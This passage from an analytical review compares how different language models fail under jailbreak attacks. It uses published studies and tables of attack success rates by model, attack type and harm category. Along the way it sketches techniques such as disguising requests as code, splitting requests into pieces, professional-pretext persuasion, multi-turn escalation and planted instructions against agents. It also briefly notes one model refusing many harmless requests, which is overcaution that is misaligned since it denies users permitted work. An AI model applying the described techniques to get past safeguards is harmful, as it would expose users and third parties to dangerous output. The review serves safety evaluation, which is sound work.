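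Training on one harm partly carried over to others, since the models complied with 89% of cybercrime requests before any of this training. But they remained weaker on harms missing from the training data, which shows that training data can cause such differences. Whether it caused those between Claude and GPT-5.4 is conjecture, because outsiders don't know what either company's safety data contain.

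Several papers make the same conjecture about their results. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) reports that an attack could succeed on more than 20 of 25 cybersecurity tasks but typically on about 16 of 25 biological or chemical ones. The paper attributes this difference to developers' training priorities but doesn't test that explanation.

A third possible explanation, with less evidence for it, is that developers' usage policies differ. Mazeika and colleagues drew HarmBench's categories from the policies of four developers, and a developer that permits a request has no reason to train its model to refuse it. A tester could check this explanation by comparing models only on requests that all their developers forbid, but none of these studies did.

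Some of the pattern may come from the harms themselves. *ECHO* (2026) used an automated attack on open models and found that the categories of harm ranked in much the same order of difficulty on each. Cybercrime and chemical and biological requests were the easiest, with success rates at or near 100% on two of the models. Harassment was the hardest, at 42% to 47% on two others. The paper concludes that difficulty depends mostly on the type of harm. But the attack rewards detailed instructions, which suit a request for malware better than a request for an insult, so the order may partly reflect the attack.

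Claude and GPT-5.4 may both be weak on cybercrime because that category is hard for models in general to defend. But Claude has a 0% attack success rate in a category that is among the easiest to attack on open models. Shared difficulty can't explain that result, so a choice by the developer is the more likely cause.

Differences between harm categories can also shrink under attack. Maple and colleagues pooled results from many models and found that plain requests got unsafe replies 1.6% of the time for violent crimes and 20.3% for sexual content. Under jailbreaks, the rates for all categories were between 14.8% and 22.7%. A model that is especially reliable at refusing plain requests about weapons may lose much of that advantage under attack, although pooling would also hide opposite differences between models that cancel out.

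Even for one model, the profile depends on the attack. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with an attack that gets the model to continue a pattern from a few examples. It worked on 75% of attempts for harassment and 40% for illegal activity, but only 12% for weapons and 3% for drugs. EvoFlint had broken the same model on 47% of the chemical and biological behaviours. The pattern attack covered just 20 requests, and its figures are per attempt, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. The paper suggests that safety training covers physical harms better than social ones, but EvoFlint's result suggests that this training doesn't protect GPT-5.4 equally well against every attack.

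## Do different attacks work on different models?

An attack that hardly ever works on one model can work most of the time on another, even with the same requests and the same judge. Hong and colleagues surveyed earlier studies and also ran 20 attacks on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests each time. Six of the models were closed, meaning an attacker could only send prompts and read replies, so on these they ran only the 16 attacks that don't need access to a model's internals.

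To choose the requests, Hong and colleagues sent 300 unaltered candidates to 29 models. They kept the 50 that got harmful replies most often and the 50 that got them least often. Search attacks could try several prompts per request, but couldn't use a conversation of several turns. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, classified each reply as harmful or not from the reply alone.

### Profiles of six closed models

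Hong and colleagues report two measures that are easy to confuse. The ASR counts every harmful reply under attack, including replies to requests that the model would have answered anyway. Induced harmfulness counts only the requests that got a safe reply without the attack and a harmful one with it. The two are related:

ASR under attack = ASR without an attack + induced harmfulness − suppression

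Suppression is the share of requests that got a harmful reply without the attack but a safe one with it. For Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, the sum is 26.0 + 29.8 − 9.6, or about 46%.

| Model | ASR without attack | Mean ASR, 16 attacks | Mean induced harmfulness | Highest ASR | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 41.8% | GPTFUZZER |
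| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 36% | DRA |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 11.0% | 10.7% | 68% | CodeChameleon |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 38.9% | 31.7% | 94% | CodeChameleon |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26% | 46.1% | 29.8% | 86% | CodeChameleon |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 49.2% | 36.8% | 91% | DRA |

GPTFUZZER is a search attack that keeps rewriting a prompt template until one version works or it runs out of tries. CodeChameleon applies a fixed disguise that turns the request into a programming task. DRA splits the request into hidden pieces and gets the model to reassemble them.

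The average attack success rate is most misleading for GPT-5.2. GPTFUZZER succeeded on 41.8% of requests to this model, while the other 15 attacks averaged about 2%. GPTFUZZER's average across all six models was 43.0%. GPT-5.2 was therefore about as vulnerable to GPTFUZZER as the other models were, though it was far less vulnerable to almost all the other attacks.

CodeChameleon's success rate varied much more from model to model. The table omits three of the six rates, but the mean of 56.3% and standard deviation of 40.7 points imply that they are about 90% for DeepSeek-V3 and about zero for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The same disguise therefore worked on at least two thirds of the requests against four models and on almost none against the other two.

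CodeChameleon succeeded on 68% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4 and 0% against GPT-5.2. If there were no interaction between model and attack, the rates would have been about 41% and 35%.

The name of a model's strongest attack is less informative. The table lists DRA for DeepSeek-V3, at 91%, but CodeChameleon did almost exactly as well. Gemini 3 Flash has a higher mean attack success rate than GPT-5.2 but a lower maximum, so an attacker who knew the best attack for each model would do slightly better against GPT-5.2, by about six requests in 100.

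### Two models with the same mean and the same spread

One way to improve on a bare average is to report how much a model's rate varies between attacks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, did this for nine closed models, most of them now well out of date, at the AI institute of China Telecom. They used 342 requests in 12 risk categories and reported results for 15 attacks on each closed model, with the mean and standard deviation. Four of the nine models had a mean of 37% or 38%. Three of those four are shown here with six of the attacks:

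| Attack | GPT-4o mini | Grok-3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories within stories | 66% | 32% | 40% |
| GPTFUZZER | 24% | 61% | 4% |
| Rewording in the past tense | 54% | 28% | 87% |
| Overloading the model with another task | 23% | 45% | 87% |
| Switching language | 10% | 42% | 19% |
| Morpheus, a multi-turn attacker | 69% | 76% | 57% |
| **Mean of all 15** | 37% | 38% | 38% |
| **Standard deviation** | 18 points | 18 points | 27 points |

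Gemini's attack success rates have a higher standard deviation than those of the other two models. For example, the overloading attack succeeded on 87% of requests to Gemini but on at most 9% of those to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-4o mini and Grok-3-mini have different weak points, even though the mean and standard deviation of their attack success rates are practically the same. The correlation between their 15 rates is only about 0.3, and most of that comes from Morpheus, the strongest attack on both. Without Morpheus, the correlation is close to zero, so you can predict almost nothing about which of the other attacks work on one model from which work on the other.

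A low standard deviation can also be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest of the nine models, 11 points, which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence of consistently strong defence. But its mean attack success rate is also 11%, and rates can't go below zero, so there was little room for a large deviation. Its rates range from 1% to 40%, and relative to their mean they vary more than any other model's.

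### Resisting an attack or failing to follow it

A low success rate doesn't always mean that the model recognised the attack and refused. Some of the other five models Hong and colleagues tested, all small and open-weight, became less harmful under attack. Ministral-8B gave a harmful reply to 55.2% of the plain requests, but its mean ASR under the 16 attacks was 24.8%. In one case it wrote a plan for a fraudulent charity when asked directly, but returned an empty reply when the same request was disguised as code.

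Attacks suppressed harmful replies on 20.3% of requests to the small models and 4.2% of requests to the closed ones. The small models were clearly more vulnerable by mean ASR (36.8% against 26.5%), but induced harmfulness did not differ detectably between the two groups (21.2% and 20.4%).

Induced harmfulness also has a drawback, which is that its maximum differs between models. The measure excludes harmful replies that a model would have given anyway, so Ministral's figure could never exceed about 45%. The limit for GPT-5.2, which gave no harmful replies to plain requests, is 100%. Reporting each model's rate of harmful replies to plain requests alongside both measures avoids most of this confusion.

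For disguises in particular, a profile measures the model's ability as well as its safety training. A model could become more vulnerable to a disguise just by getting better at decoding it.

### How much depends on the attacker's set-up

Hong and colleagues found no stable ranking of attack types, which would have let testers run only one or two attacks of each type. Disguises appeared to have an advantage of 2.3 percentage points against the closed models, but removing one attack, CodeChameleon, turned this into a disadvantage of 1.7 points. Search with the help of a language model appeared to have an advantage of 3.9 points against the small models, which became a disadvantage of 2.0 points without GPTFUZZER.

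An attack's success rate can vary a lot even against the same model, depending on how the attack is set up. ABJAttack uses a second language model, the assistant, to rewrite each request. Against Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 27% of requests when Qwen3-8B was also the assistant and on 61% when the assistant was Vicuna-13B, an older open model with little training to refuse. With the more capable GPT-5.2 as the assistant, it succeeded on only 42%, partly because GPT-5.2 sometimes refused to rewrite the requests.

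The choice of assistant also changed which requests succeeded. Out of 100 requests, the attack worked on 44 with GPT-4o mini as the assistant and 42 with GPT-5.2. Only 18 requests succeeded with both, about as many as would overlap by chance. An attacker who could use the best of the four assistants for each request would have succeeded on 88%.

Profiles from different studies are hard to combine because their set-ups differ. Hong and colleagues report that GPTFUZZER succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, while Chen and colleagues report 18% for the same attack on the same model. The choice of requests probably explains part of the gap. Llama complied with 41% of Hong's requests without any attack, whereas Chen and colleagues kept only requests that leading models consistently refused. The number of tries and the judge may also have contributed.

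Judges disagree much more about some attacks than others. Chen and colleagues had 19 automated judges assess attacks on Vicuna-7B. The judges reported success rates from 2% to 98% for one search attack, but from 49% to 51% for another attack. Hong and colleagues found that the verdicts of one judge, the HarmBench classifier, could depend on which prompt it was given with a reply. It marked 83% to 94% of replies to ABJAttack as harmful when given the disguised prompt, and 3% to 18% when given the original request. As with harm categories, the judge may therefore affect a comparison of two attacks on one model more than a comparison of two models under one attack.

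Small gaps between models mean little because they can reverse when an attack is rerun. In the main run, GPTFUZZER succeeded more often against Qwen3-8B (97%) than against Llama-3.1-8B (90%), but in three repeat runs it averaged 93.7% against Qwen and 100% against Llama. Variation between runs could explain the six-point gap between the maximum rates for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but the 68-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 on CodeChameleon is far too large for that.

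### Single prompts and conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested attacks spread over a conversation, which Hong and colleagues didn't, and compared them with single prompts on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also made 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, adapting to the model's replies.

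The single-prompt ASR ranged from 2.2% to 64.9%, and the conversational ASR from 7.9% to 88.3%. The order of the models changed a great deal:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
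| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning look almost equally vulnerable if only single prompts are tested. Their single-prompt attack success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but their conversational rates differ by 80 points. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest rate of the 15 models on single prompts and the lowest in conversations. GPT-5.4 resisted single prompts very well, but its conversational rate was about twice that of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano.

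The test's single prompts and conversations don't seem to ask for the same things, so some of the change in order may come from the harms requested. For single prompts, the content with the highest success rates was hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while for conversations it included murder and extracting a model's hidden instructions. *MultiBreak* (2026) used the same harmful aims in both formats and also found weaknesses in conversation that single prompts missed.

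Conversations can also give an attacker more chances. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), some multi-turn methods lost much of their advantage when the researchers limited how much the methods could search. Extra chances might explain part of the rise for Gemini and GPT-5.4, but they can't explain why all three Amazon models did better in conversations.

The conversational rates are also less precise than the number of attacks suggests. Each model faced an average of about 466 attacks across only about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation are not independent. For GPT-5.4, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if all attacks were independent and nearly 9 if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together. With either margin, the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok is real, but the order of the eight models with rates between 7.9% and 16.2% is doubtful.

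Conley and Chang also divided the conversations into five strategies, including role-play, gradual escalation and splitting a request into parts. The average success rate varied only from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.5 to 89.3 percentage points. They therefore argue that developers should publish a rate for each strategy.

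The wide gaps between models only weakly support that recommendation. The most and least vulnerable models are 80.4 points apart overall, so every strategy would show a gap of about 80 points even if each model were equally vulnerable to all five. Grok without reasoning did have high rates on all five. Better evidence comes from Conley and Chang's observation that some models with low overall rates still varied materially between strategies.

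Cisco's commercial interest matters more for its advice than for the measured rates. Cisco concludes that companies need protection outside the model and names its own product, AI Defense, as an example of what the findings can inform. But Cisco's researchers also chose the prompts, partly for their high success rates, and tested the models without the filters a deployer might add, so the rates are better suited to comparing models than to predicting how often attacks would succeed on a finished product.

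Turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate of conversational attacks against it. Chen and colleagues had suggested that reasoning might make models easier to jailbreak, because attacks had a mean success rate of 50% on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and only 31% on Llama 3.1. But those two models differ in many other ways. The Grok comparison is better evidence because it changes only the reasoning setting, though it covers just one model.

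### Why one attack may work where another fails

If all attacks exploited the same internal weakness, models would differ mainly in how severe that weakness was. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for a shared weakness in five open-weight models with roughly three to eight billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether each jailbreak would succeed.

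When the training data included examples of every attack method, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and over 80% on three. Guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models. If the attacks had worked through one simple shared feature, probes trained on the other methods should have detected it in the omitted one.

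The exception was Ministral-8B, where average accuracy was between 74% and 79%. Kirch and colleagues describe it as lacking explicit safety training. Perhaps attacks on such a model are more alike because they have fewer defenses to get around, but one model isn't enough to tell.

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the features their probes had found affect behaviour by shifting the models' activations in the directions the probes associated with success or failure. With the best type of probe, shifting towards success raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, and shifting towards failure lowered it to about 5%. The features therefore have some causal influence, even if they don't carry over from one attack to another.

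Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes can't detect. The drop in accuracy could also come from unbalanced test sets. The held-out tests appear to include all 300 requests for each method, so they wouldn't have had equal numbers of successes and failures. A probe that detected the right feature could then score badly if its threshold was set for a different success rate.

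The experiment also compares different attacks on the same model, so it explains differences between models only indirectly. If attacks exploit separate features, training could remove one weakness and leave another, and two developers could easily end up with different gaps. The results are consistent with this. Of the 35 methods, the most successful against Gemma was a fake encyclopedia article. Role-play worked best against Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and dictating how the reply begins worked best against Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

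In Hong and colleagues' test, by contrast, GPTFUZZER was the strongest of the 16 attacks on all five small models. That doesn't necessarily mean the models share a weakness, because a search attack adapts to its target and may find a different weakness in each. Probes could help settle this for open-weight models, but only the developers of closed models have the access needed to run probes on them.

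## Do weak points belong to a developer, to a version, or to all models?

Suppose a test finds that one company's model is weak against cybercrime requests. If the weakness belongs to the developer, it should also appear in the company's other models and in its next release. If it belongs to the version, every release needs its own test. If all models share it, the result doesn't help in choosing between them, but it does show where they all need extra protection.

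### Three models from one developer

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two attacks, one-shot persuasion and tree search, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 902 times against Opus 4.8 (5.76%), 426 times against Fable 5 (2.72%) and 1,282 times against Fable 5.1 (8.19%), the newest of the three. Fable 5 was a large improvement on Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was worse than either.

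The study's counts give these rates by category:

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Sexual, violent and offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Discrimination, harassment and hate | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
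| Bad advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

The profiles have little in common. Across the ten categories, the correlation is about 0.5 between the two Fable models, about 0.3 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and zero between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Knowing where Opus 4.8 is weak therefore doesn't help predict where Fable 5.1 is weak.

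The subcategories differ even more. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and on developing exploits (21.9%). Neither Fable model had any failures on exploits. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 had few weak spots, but its 21.7% rate on misinformation was the highest of the three models. These are the extremes of 165 rates, 55 for each model, and some come from small subcategories, so chance has probably exaggerated them. The misinformation subcategory can have at most about 94 requests, because Fable 5 had 41 failures in the whole category that contains it.

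*EvoFlint* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, failed on 91% of cybercrime requests. That test used a different attack, but together the two results suggest that cybercrime is not a weakness of Anthropic's models in general, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had this weakness and the two Fable models hardly did.

### Is one of the three better at everything?

Franco concludes that no model dominates the others, meaning that none is at least as good in every category. This is strictly true. Fable 5 has a lower rate than Fable 5.1 in nine categories, but on child safety it had 77 failures in about 1,500 attempts and Fable 5.1 had 75. Franco describes this as Fable 5's only loss, but by the study's own counts it also lost to Opus 4.8 on information and politics, with 41 failures to 37. Fable 5 therefore has a lower rate than both other models in eight categories, not nine.

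Differences of two and four failures could easily be due to chance, and they would matter only if the categories were weighted very unevenly. If the other nine categories split the remaining weight equally, child safety would need about 98% of the total for Fable 5.1 to rank ahead of Fable 5, and information and politics would need about 90% for Opus 4.8 to do so. Judged by these ten categories, Fable 5 is therefore the safest of the three for practically any use. The exception is a deployer worried specifically about misinformation, because finer categories can reveal a weakness that a broader category's average hides.

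Which of the other two models, Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.8, is safer depends on the use. Fable 5.1 has much lower attack success rates on cybersecurity and child safety and a somewhat lower one on privacy, but higher rates in the remaining seven categories. It is 8.1 points better than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and 5.3 points worse on economic crime. For a deployer who cares only about those two categories, Fable 5.1 is therefore safer if cybersecurity makes up more than 5.3 ÷ (8.1 + 5.3), or about 40%, of the mix. Opus 4.8 leads overall by 2.4 points, or by 1.7 if all ten categories have equal weight.

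The order of these two models also depends on how many of the judges' five votes a success requires. Franco required four. If one is enough, Opus 4.8 has the higher rate, by 10.4% to 9.9%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate however many votes are required.

### Persuasion, search and silence

The three models differ far more under persuasion than under tree search. Persuasion succeeded against Fable 5 no more than 0.8% of the time in any category. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message did almost as well overall as a full tree search, and it did better on economic crime (15.7% compared with 11.3%). Successful framings tended to be professional, such as a compliance team modelling fraud or a novelist writing a violent scene.

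Part of the difference between the models comes from silence. Sometimes a model returned nothing at all, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 on 76.4% and Fable 5 on only 56.1%. A written refusal counts as text here. Franco recalculated each model's rates without the empty replies:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
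| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears under tree search, but Fable 5.1's rate under persuasion is still about 14 times Fable 5's. Franco infers that Fable 5 resists search mainly by declining to engage, whereas the models really differ in their resistance to persuasion. One passage overstates the result by putting the gap between the two Fable models under search at "exactly zero", when the rates are 9.74% and 12.07%.

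The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because each model answered a different set of prompts. Fable 5 answered only about half of the tree-search attempts. If it had answered them all, its rate would have been higher than 9.74% if the unanswered requests were the ones where it was most likely to fail, and lower if they were mostly ones it would have refused. Comparing the models only on prompts that all three answered would remove this problem but leave out many prompts.

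An attacker gets no help from an empty reply, so the rate over all attempts better measures how much harm a model would do. The rate over answered attempts is more useful for predicting what would happen if the developer made the model less evasive. Fable 5's developer has a reason to do that, because the model also turns down many harmless requests, as its score on graduate-level science questions showed.

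### The attacker changed between rounds

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first, using a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B without its safety training as the attacker. By the time Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, that model was no longer the strongest available, so a similarly altered Qwen3.8-27B replaced it. The model that scored replies during the tree search also changed. Any difference between Fable 5.1 and the other two could therefore be partly due to these changes.

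Franco gives three reasons to think the attacker explains only part of the difference between the Fable models. First, a stronger attacker should help about equally with both attacks, but the gap between the models is far larger under persuasion. Second, a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer, yet Fable 5.1's failure rate on child safety under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Third, the two attackers are similar in size and origin.

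The first reason is weak. A persuasion attack gets only one try, so a better writer could easily help it more than it would help a search, which can correct a poor first draft. In Hong and colleagues' test, changing the model that rewrote the requests more than doubled one attack's success rate. The second reason is better, but it supports only the findings in Fable 5.1's favour. A stronger attacker could partly explain why Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 on fraud and manipulation, but not why it does better on cybersecurity and child safety. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco hasn't done so.

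The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, and it shows that versions differ in where they are weak as well as in how weak they are overall. Opus 4.8's attack success rate is more than 30 times Fable 5's on cybersecurity but slightly lower on information and politics.

### Do one developer's models resemble each other?

Anthropic's models could differ from one another and still resemble each other more than they resemble other developers' models. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. It places attack prompts on a 25-by-25 grid, where one axis is how indirectly the prompt makes its request and the other is how much authority the writer claims. For each cell, an automated search keeps the prompt that has drawn the most harmful reply so far, then varies the kept prompts to fill more cells. Two judge models score each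 reply on ten kinds of harm, and the highest of the ten scores is used as the reply's score.

The researchers compared the filled cells of five models. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of cells filled in both, divided by the number filled in at least one. If two models have the same number of filled cells, an overlap of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of them.

| Models compared | Overlap |
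|---|---|
| Three Anthropic models with each other | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Anthropic models with Llama 4 Maverick or Mistral Large 3 | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with Mistral Large 3 | 0.69 |

The weak points of the Anthropic models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) were no more similar to each other than to those of the Meta and Mistral models. The most similar pair of models came from two different companies.

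These figures are rough. The search had only 3,000 queries per model and on average filled less than 30% of the grid. For Llama 4 Maverick, the filled share was 24%, with a standard deviation of 15 points over three runs. The paper's counts of how many models exploited each cell add up to only 489 of the 625 cells. The overlaps also appear to include every cell the search filled, even those where the reply was fairly harmless. Two random quarters of the grid would overlap by about 0.14, so all the pairs overlap much more than they would by chance, but this may be partly because the search tends to reach the same cells on any target.

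The same paper's main experiment included two OpenAI models and ran for 15,000 queries per model. The search found 146 cells with clearly harmful replies on the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and none on GPT-5 mini.

A study of food safety gives a sharper comparison. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooking Up Risks*, put 2,124 malicious questions about food to twelve models, using eight attacks. Two of the developers with more than one model in the test were DeepSeek and Google:

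| Attack | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text | 91% | 84% | 67% | 12% |
| Language games | 59% | 61% | 49% | 3% |
| Tree search | 50% | 43% | 44% | 31% |
| Humour | 24% | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| **Mean of all eight** | 34% | 31% | 28% | 9% |

The DeepSeek models have very similar weak points, with a correlation of 0.97 across the eight attacks. The correlation is only 0.42 between the two Gemini models and 0.35 between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is far closer to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.96) than to the other Gemini model. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only eight attacks. The two Gemini models also differ in generation and presumably in size, but a deployer who treats "Gemini" as one thing would ignore those differences.

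### Which models share jailbreaks?

If models share weak points, an attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then use it on a closed one. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) introduces a multi-turn attack and reports that it often transfers better to related models than to unrelated ones, so a shared developer makes some difference to whether an attack transfers.

A model's developer is far from a reliable guide to its weak points, though. For the AutoDAN attack in the food-safety study, Luo and colleagues optimised prompts against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where all 2,124 worked. The same prompts succeeded on 98.8% of the questions with a Mistral model but on only 0.85% with Muse Glimmer 30B, a newer Meta model, which had the lowest rate of the twelve models.

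Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a better way than the developer's name to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. They ran the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma lines. The prompts came from applying 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests. For every pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's strength on the first predicted its success on the second. Their score is the chance that a prompt that broke the second model was stronger on the first model than a prompt that failed on the second. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

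The similarity measure compares how two models represent 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, it finds the 100 others with the closest internal representations in each model, then calculates how much the two sets overlap. Using harmless instructions keeps the measure separate from the models' safety training, which mainly affects how they handle sensitive requests.

No pair of models with very similar representations had poor jailbreak transfer. Among dissimilar pairs, transfer varied widely and was sometimes good. Similarity therefore looks close to sufficient for transfer but not necessary, though the two were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

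Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer. They trained three models to imitate harmless replies from a model in a different line. Similarity rose in all three cases (from 0.28 to 0.42 for a Qwen model trained on Gemma's replies), and jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then transferred better to the original. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit ways of representing text that many models share, rather than quirks of one model's safety training.

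The experiment supports a causal link, but training also changes which prompts count as strong on the imitator. If only the most powerful jailbreaks remained in that group, transfer would improve even if the models had become no more similar. The conclusion is too broad if it means that quirks don't matter, because a predictor can work well on average while two models still differ on many individual prompts.

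### How much comes from a single training run?

Even two models with the same developer, data and safety training can have different weak points. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three small models for each of 25 sets of training text. The three came from separate runs of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text. The runs differed only in a random seed, which sets the model's initial values and the order of the data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each of these 75 models, using the same examples in a different order. This gave 150 models of about a billion parameters each. The researchers collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

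They then compared pairs of models by correlating how often each prompt got past their refusals, after correcting for sampling noise:

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 |

Changing the training run had a far larger effect than also changing the text. Even repeating one run from its original seed on different hardware gave a correlation of only about 0.84 with the original, so tiny differences in computation during training are enough to change which jailbreaks work.

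Correlations of around 0.8 also mean that the models largely agree. Some of this agreement is expected, because nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreak templates. The disagreement can still be serious for a tester. Among 91 templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text. A template that led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model lost that lead on a model from a separate run about a quarter of the time.

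In these experiments, the choice of text accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often models failed overall, although the uncertainty is wide (12% to 70%). It had only a small effect on the pattern of a model's weaknesses.

The results may not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger. All the models in the main experiment had the same safety training, so the experiment can't show how much differences between companies' safety training would add. Chang and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, and their judge missed many refusals, though the pattern also appeared when people labelled a sample.

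A point release built on the same pretraining run as its predecessor may not keep the same weak points. The repeated safety training in this experiment differed only in the order of its examples, whereas a company can change the content. Outsiders don't know whether Fable 5.1 shares a pretraining run with Fable 5. If it does, later training or added safeguards probably changed its profile a good deal, allowing for the change of attacker. If it doesn't, this experiment would lead us to expect new weak points. Either way, a deployer couldn't safely reuse the old test results.

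### Weaknesses that all models share

Some weaknesses appear in models from many developers. Luo and colleagues sorted their food questions into five categories based on US government guidance: contamination, preparation, temperature control, hygiene and storage. Temperature control had the highest attack success rate on all twelve models, which came from nine developers. Such agreement would be almost impossible if each model's weakest category were a matter of chance.

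The shared weakness is small, however. The average rate was 29.75% for temperature control and between 24.55% and 25.70% for the other four categories. That difference of about five points is much smaller than the differences between models, whose overall rates ran from 7.7% to 50.6%. All the models faced the same questions, so the ones about temperature may have sounded more innocent than the rest. All five categories also concern food, and a developer is unlikely to have built a special safeguard for just one of them. Shared weaknesses should be easiest to find in a subject that no developer has singled out.

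The most effective attack varied much more between models than the hardest category did. Tree search was the most effective on five of the twelve models, reversed text on another five, and AutoDAN on the remaining two. One experiment can therefore find both a category that is hard for all the models and a strongest attack that depends on the model.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence against model-specific profiles. It tested 13 models as agents, which can use tools to share files, make payments or change settings. A simulated user tried over many turns to get the agent to do something its instructions forbade, adapting to what the agent had done so far. Conversations averaged 14.7 turns. The main measure is the share of adversarial conversations in which the agent carried out or enabled the forbidden action.

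The researchers divided the attacks into five groups, shown here for six of the models:

| Model | Combining tools | Planted instructions | Persistent context | Gradual steering | Exploiting approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 14% | 13% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 24% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
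| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 44% | 41% | 39% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 66% | 61% | 58% | 57% | 53% |

All 13 models rank in the same order in all five of these groups, though Asif and colleagues call the order only "largely stable". Combining tools is the most effective approach against every model, and exploiting approvals is the least effective. The order of the models also barely changes between subject areas. It is the same in finance, governance, office work and tasks that span several areas. In software operations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna swap places and two other models tie.

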